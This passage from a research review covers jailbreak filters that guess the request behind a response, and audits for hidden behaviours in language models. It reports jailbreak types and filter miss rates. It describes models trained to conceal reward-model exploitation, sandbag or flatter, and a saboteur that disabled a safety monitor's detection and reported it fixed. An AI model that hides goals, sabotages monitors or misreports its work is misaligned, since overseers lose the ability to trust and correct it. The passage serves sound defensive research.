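Yerram and colleagues used TRLMs to strengthen a filter that checks users' questions. If the filter passes a question, the model answers it, and a TRLM writes several questions that could have led to the answer. The same filter checks these questions, and the system blocks the answer if the filter flags more than a set number of them.

In this design the filter decides, whereas backtranslation relies on the model to refuse. This matters because a model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it. *Prefix Probing* (2025) found that this happened with about 5% of harmful prompts. Backtranslation would let such responses through, but a separate filter might stop them.

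The experiments used GPT-3.5 as the filter, which missed 11 of 43 questions that people had labelled harmful and 72 of 472 successful jailbreaks. The researchers included only these misses in the harmful test sets, so the filter alone has a 100% miss rate in the first two columns below. They also tested 49 ordinary harmless questions and 48 that sound alarming but are safe, such as a request for a political cartoon about gun violence. The system blocked an answer if the filter flagged more than two of the guessed questions.

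| System | Harmful questions missed | Jailbreaks missed | Ordinary questions blocked | Alarming-sounding questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Filter with TRLM-Ba | 18% | 53% | 8% | 0% |
| Filter with TRLM-Fo | 0% | 36% | 2% | 17% |

Across the full sets, adding TRLM-Ba reduced the share of harmful questions that got through from 26% to 5%, and the share of jailbreaks from 15% to 8%. It also blocked about four of the 49 harmless questions, though Yerram and colleagues call this effect negligible. With a limit of four flagged questions instead of two, it blocked only one harmless question but missed 65% of the 72 jailbreaks.

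### Is it better to judge the response directly?

A guessed request adds no evidence about the user beyond what is in the response. It can still help by putting that evidence into a form that the next check handles better. For example, a filter designed for questions may recognise a short request for help stealing from a charity more easily than a long plan for the theft written in businesslike language.

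This advantage is greatest when the available judges are weak. In the backtranslation tests, Llama 2 and Vicuna rated most harmless responses as unethical or illegal. Wang and colleagues therefore had the self-rating defence block only responses with the maximum score, which made it a weak competitor. Guessing the request may be unnecessary with a stronger judge. In Yerram and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 caught all 43 harmful questions when it read both the question and the answer, though it also flagged 19% of the harmless questions in that set. GPT-3.5 missed 33% of the harmful ones when it read only the answers.

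A guessed request can also serve as input to a classifier. In *AutoDefense*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024) used several copies of a model to analyse the intention behind a response, guess possible requests and make a final judgement. The researchers withheld the original prompt because it may contain the jailbreak. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, works best with both a prompt and a response, so they gave it the guessed prompts. In a system based on Llama 2 7B, this reduced the share of harmless responses blocked from 37.3% to 6.8%, but successful attacks rose from 3.1% to 11.1%.

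Wit and Pang (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, found a similar trade-off. They collected 390 GPT-3.5 responses to each of three kinds of jailbreak, then compared a single direct judge with the three-part system.

| Jailbreak | Harmful responses passed: direct judge | Harmful responses passed: with guessing | Harmless responses blocked: direct judge | Harmless responses blocked: with guessing |
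|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules against refusing | 5 of 190 | 41 of 190 | 27 of 200 | 2 of 200 |
| Role-play | 5 of 116 | 31 of 116 | 200 of 274 | 3 of 274 |
| Two answers, one from an unrestricted character | 6 of 215 | 139 of 215 | 110 of 175 | 19 of 175 |

The system with guessing was more lenient in every case, and it classified more responses correctly only for the role-play jailbreak. The guesses may not fully explain these differences, because that system also analysed intentions separately and used different instructions. Some errors are debatable. For example, GPT-4.1, whose labels were treated as correct, labelled a list of programming languages common in malware as harmful, whereas both systems classified it as factual.

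The backward step is therefore most likely to help when the original prompt would mislead the judge. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding harmless Wikipedia articles to an unsafe request made safety filters more likely to classify it as safe. A filter that works from the response avoids those articles. But a direct judge can also be told to give the prompt little weight. The judge in *TrajGuard* (2026), for example, decides mainly from the response and treats the request only as context. If such a judge is reliable, guessing the request is unlikely to add much.

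How much an extra filter can catch also depends on the model it protects. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (*PandaGuard*, 2025) tested 49 models and found that, with no added defence, attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 but over 20% of the time against DeepSeek-R1. Newer models were not consistently safer than older ones. The researchers list backtranslation among their defences but describe it as translation between languages, so their results may not apply to guessing the request behind a response.

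### How the guess can fail

A harmful request can lead to a harmless-looking response. If a burglar asks when a certain street is quietest, the answer might be a few sentences about commuting, and the natural guess would be a question about traffic. Responses in cipher cause a similar problem, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The model that guesses the request may also be too ready to assume an innocent purpose. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes reasoning models that identify a risk in a request, then justify answering by assuming that the user has an educational or defensive purpose.

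The opposite mistake is to read harm into an innocent response. A warning about which cleaning products produce toxic gas could answer a worried parent's question, but a model told to choose the most harmful explanation might guess that the user wanted to make the gas. The check in backtranslation's third step might not help, because the warning may be fairly probable under both requests. *IntentionReasoner* (2025), which works from the user's prompt, describes both a good and a harmful intention before deciding how risky the request is. A system that guesses from responses could do the same.

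Guessing also takes time. On ordinary prompts, backtranslation increased Vicuna's average response time from 42 to 87 seconds. Stopping the answer to the guessed request after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to detect a refusal, reduced this to 50 seconds, compared with 66 for self-rating. The defence then stopped 96% of one kind of attack, down from 98%. The system also needs a substantial part of the response before it can guess the request, so a user may have to wait instead of seeing the text as the model writes it.

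Harm that builds up over a conversation is harder to detect, because each response may suggest an innocent request. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) addresses this with an intent analyser that reads the whole conversation, but it starts from the user's messages. A filter that starts from the responses would also have to consider them together and guess one purpose behind them all.

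AI agents raise the same difficulty, since a harmful task may consist of many ordinary steps. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) checks whether each action by an agent that operates a computer serves the user's stated objective. This can reveal that a malicious web page has diverted the agent, but it doesn't help if the user has disguised a harmful objective.

Some actions can be blocked without inferring their purpose. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions if it sees every action of a running program and can stop each one. By contrast, no filter that inspects outputs can perfectly enforce a rule defined by meaning or effect, though it may be accurate enough for ordinary use. An operator could therefore block an agent from deleting backups whatever the request was, and guess at intent only for actions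 that are harmful in some circumstances but not others.

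## How much does backward inference add to an alignment audit?

Backward inference gives auditors useful leads, but so far it has seldom determined an audit's result by itself. On the main public benchmark, an automated auditor identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs by chatting with the model, and in up to 58.0% with tools that draw out what the model learned in training. These tools barely helped on the hardest models.

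A filter that guesses the request behind a response at least has the response. An alignment auditor has a whole model and often doesn't know which of its outputs need explaining. The auditor chooses prompts x₁, x₂ and so on, sees responses y₁, y₂ and so on, and has to infer a hidden behaviour b:

P(b | responses) ∝ P(b) × p(y₁ | x₁, b) × p(y₂ | x₂, b) × …

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model flatters researchers from one particular company. The model acts the same with everybody else whether or not it has this behaviour, so 1,000 conversations with other users leave the probability at 1%. Suppose also that when a researcher from the company presents a weak idea, the model gives unqualified praise 90% of the time if it has the behaviour and 5% of the time if it doesn't. One conversation with such praise raises the probability to 15%, and a second independent one raises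 it to 77%. The inference is easy once the auditor has thought of the right prompt. Trained investigators can search for prompts, but they need a target behaviour, and trigger scanners need a test that recognises the behaviour.

### A game with a hidden goal

In an auditing game, one group plants a problem in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran earlier that year with four human teams. The model's hidden goal was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that score responses during training, by exploiting errors in their scoring.

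The training material described 52 such mistakes. In one example cited in *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, the material claimed that reward models prefer numbers with a decimal place, even in a sentence like "August has 31.0 days". A team could notice the odd decimals and still miss the goal that connected them to the other habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal. Auditors did much worse in a later game with five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

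The public copy of the hidden-goal model shows that an audit can uncover a model's biases without uncovering the goal behind them. When Shenoy and colleagues asked the model 100 general questions about itself, its answers revealed 2 of its 52 biases. With their introspection adapter, the add-on that trains a model to describe its own learned behaviour, its answers revealed 16. One of these was a bias the training had described but never directly taught. But the answers never stated that the model was trying to score well with reward models.

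### Automating the auditor

A human team can play the hidden-goal game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In 2025, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic therefore built an investigator agent that could play it repeatedly. The agent could chat with the model, search the training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activations. In one run, it used the interpretability tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

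The agent found the goal in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another process combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Winning the game depended on interpretability and searching the training data, and an outside auditor with text-only access could do neither. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so it may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

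A separate agent held hundreds of probing conversations at once and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It found them by producing many possibly worrying transcripts, which a person then had to read.

### AuditBench

Results from a single game may not carry over to other models. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* proposes judging auditing tools by how much they improve an agent's performance on a standard set of tests. AuditBench is one such set, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in nearly every conversation. Others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of foreign policy, appear only when a particular subject comes up.

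Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used two methods to train each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, had shown the behaviour. All the models then played the part of PRISM-4.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that, at this stage, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations on about 9%. The researchers therefore collected confessions and had a language model rewrite them without the admissions. They trained one version of each model to imitate the rewritten responses. They trained a second version both to imitate the rewrites and to avoid the original confessions, using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), and this concealed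 the behaviour better. With fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training, there are 56 models in total.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if a language-model judge decided that any guess matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool. Allowing ten guesses is generous because a common fault such as flattery can appear on the list without any evidence, as happened when Hu and colleagues scored an empty prompt in their tests of SALVE.

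| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | A helper model writes openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper | The helper sets up situations and the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | The helper writes prompts and the first words of the target's responses | 51.6% |
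| Any of these three without a helper | The agent has to set up each sample itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Gives the agent summaries of automated red-teaming conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a vector for honesty to the target's activations | 22.3% |

The helper writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and runs the target on all of them. It made a large difference on the models trained on documents, where text completion reached 86.6% with the weaker concealment training and 82.6% with KTO. The format may partly explain this, because a model that learned about its behaviour from documents can reveal it by writing another document.

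The gains largely disappeared on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. On these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 did worse than chat. The average success rate across tools was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% for the easiest group of models. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model that hides its aims, so the overall figure of 58.0% is a poor guide to how a real audit would go.

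These figures come from a corrected version of the benchmark, for which the researchers fixed the KTO training data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Some of the original KTO data had a user's message in place of the assistant's response, and the affected models often generated a user's reply after their own responses. The 59% success rate that Shenoy and colleagues reported for their adapter appears to predate the correction, so it can't be compared directly with 58.0%.

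### Having the model write the user's message

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers showing where each turn begins. The text normally ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. In user persona sampling, it ends with the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model writes a likely user message. Microsoft's trigger scanner begins in much the same way.

In Bayes' rule terms, this samples from the model's own p(x), its expectations about inputs, rather than from p(x | y), because the auditor hasn't specified an output. It can still get around concealment, since a model that has learned to reveal nothing as the assistant may reveal more when it writes as somebody else.

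The clearest success was with a behaviour called Contextual Optimism, in which the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everybody else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting, and none of the interpretability or steering tools helped. When the model was made to write user messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as researchers from different AI companies and saw the favouritism. With the weaker concealment training, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations. The second result is more surprising because the training on conversations taught that model to predict only the assistant's messages, not the users'.

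A sampled message shows what the model associates with its users, but those associations don't necessarily change its behaviour. A model trained on programming conversations will write programming questions whether or not it hides anything. The agent's comparison between companies was therefore an essential part of the evidence. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) uses a similar check on a model with a planted loyalty to one party. It repeats the audit with four other parties in place of the real one, to test whether the model would favour any plausible candidate. It also varies how much the auditor knows in advance, starting with only the fact that models can have hidden objectives.

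### When an agent has the evidence but misses the answer

A tool can produce good evidence without improving the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They found it by testing whether each tool's output, on its own, contained enough information to identify the behaviour, and comparing the results with how often the agent succeeded.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent could choose the first words of the model's response, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper removes much of this problem by supplying many unusual inputs at once.

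Tools can also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They identified a model that gave in to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents without summaries. But they found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents that only chatted with the model. The problem with honesty steering was that the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

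Even relevant evidence may not lead agents to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into labelled features, found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. In another case, the summaries described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agents mistook this for flattery. Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of helper to matter less as agents improve.

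### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who also has the model from before the suspicious training can look directly at what changed. The method in *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* subtracts the old weights from the new ones and splits each difference into components, ordered by size:

W_new − W_old = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each σ is the size of a component, and the vectors u and v give its direction. The method keeps only the largest component and adds it back to the old weights. The resulting model then answers 15 general questions about its quirks. This should work if the largest component carries the planted behaviour and the smaller ones carry the concealment, which is unproven but fits the results. Success rates were 85–98% on AuditBench models trained on documents and 18–38% on those trained on conversations. Removing the concealment helps most with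 models that would have confessed without it. The agent was GPT-5, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

The method did badly on the copy of the hidden-goal model, which has 52 biases. Keeping only the largest component works best when there is one thing to find, and with one component the agent identified none of the biases. With two or three components it identified three biases, and it began to suspect that reward models were involved only when it had three components.

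*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* adds a method that needs only the models' outputs. As the new model generates text, the method exaggerates the difference between that model's token scores and those of a reference model. It performed about as well. The method can also work without the earlier version of the model, by using a reference with a safety prompt.

Kocher and colleagues don't generate text at all. They run both models on ordinary web pages and calculate, for each possible next token v after a passage x,

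Δ(v, x) = score of v in the new model − score of v in the old model

They then count which tokens most often have the largest score increases. After any passage, ranking tokens by this increase gives the same order as ranking them by the log ratio used in inverse reinforcement learning, because converting scores to probabilities shifts every token's log ratio by the same amount. For instance, a model trained on false facts about baking gave higher scores to "cake" in passages about other things. In models with planted biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. An auditor would still have to work out what the model does with the subjects these tokens point to.

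Introspection adapters have also improved. An adapter can memorise the limited number of models in its training set. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) creates more training examples by averaging the weights of two models and teaching the adapter to describe both behaviours. This raised the share of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

### Which of these tools invert a model?

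Most of AuditBench's tools don't invert a model in the strict sense. With prefilling and text completion, the auditor varies the input and observes the output. User persona sampling is closer because it returns inputs, but it doesn't start from an output that needs explaining. None of the benchmark's 13 set-ups takes a suspicious response and searches for the prompt that best explains it.

The comparison methods fit the term "backward inference" better, because they treat the trained model as the output and work back to what the training taught it. An introspection adapter is an inverse model in the same sense as the models that reconstruct prompts, since it learns from many pairs of known causes and effects. These methods have worked best where the planted behaviour changed the weights in a simple way. The investigator agent also reasons backward, from responses to a hidden behaviour, but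 only in the sense that any investigation does.

### A test of a working audit

Anthropic used its auditing agents in the pre-release assessment of Claude Opus 4, and *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* notes that methods from the hidden-goal game influenced later audits of Anthropic's products. The best evidence of how well such audits work comes from Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, added two harmless versions, and ran a lighter form of the company's usual audit on all five.

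An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 scenarios. A researcher who does this kind of review in real audits then had two hours to examine the results. The researcher identified all five models correctly and was more than 97% confident that each saboteur was one. In one transcript, a saboteur asked to repair a crashing safety monitor made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported the problem fixed.

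The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts nearly always described the sabotage correctly, but the agent lost this information when it combined thousands of them. The harmless versions also behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs stand out less. The researcher succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour.

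So the audit succeeded by working forward, from many scenarios to bad behaviour, but it missed a shorter route. When Treutlein and colleagues had one saboteur continue the words "The next time I'm deployed," outside its role as the assistant, it wrote that it planned to sabotage Anthropic with vulnerabilities and backdoors. Its training data came from a model whose system prompt called for sabotage, but the researchers had removed that prompt before training. They suggest that the goal may have passed through the data by subliminal learning, in which case the continuation reflects a prompt that the saboteur was never trained on.

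These saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, so the test provides little evidence about a model that sabotages work subtly or behaves well whenever it suspects an audit.

### Do planted behaviours resemble real ones?

The hidden-goal model is somewhat realistic, because *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* points out that real models also exploit flaws in reward models, and that this contributes to flattery. But the model's developers taught it the goal deliberately. A goal that emerged over long and varied training might be spread more widely through the weights and be harder to separate from what else the model learned.

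Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be unrealistically easy to audit for this reason. Kocher and colleagues tested this by mixing ordinary text into the training data, up to twice as much as the planted material. An earlier method based on activations got worse, while theirs continued to find more relevant tokens. The added text makes the test harder, but someone still chose and planted the behaviour.

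Behaviours that nobody planted are a better test. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, briefly train a model on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small, random share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some situations should pick it up more easily. They measure

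recovered behaviour = strength after limited training / strength after full training

They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. Their ordinary test prompts showed no sign of this, and Chowdhury and colleagues had needed a large search to find prompts that did. With 5% of the trainable weights free to change, false claims about running code scored 0.64. Angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the large search had not found, both scored 0.00. Safety training may simply make those two harder to teach. However, in Google's Gemma 3 27B, a known tendency to express distress also emerged with fewer weights than two harmless habits, answering in Greek and constantly mentioning birds.

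The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, using examples that were only related to the planted behaviours. Kane and colleagues chose those seven partly because the models showed their behaviour clearly, and have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit. With this method, the auditor does not have to find the situation that brings out a behaviour, but still has to suspect the behaviour first.
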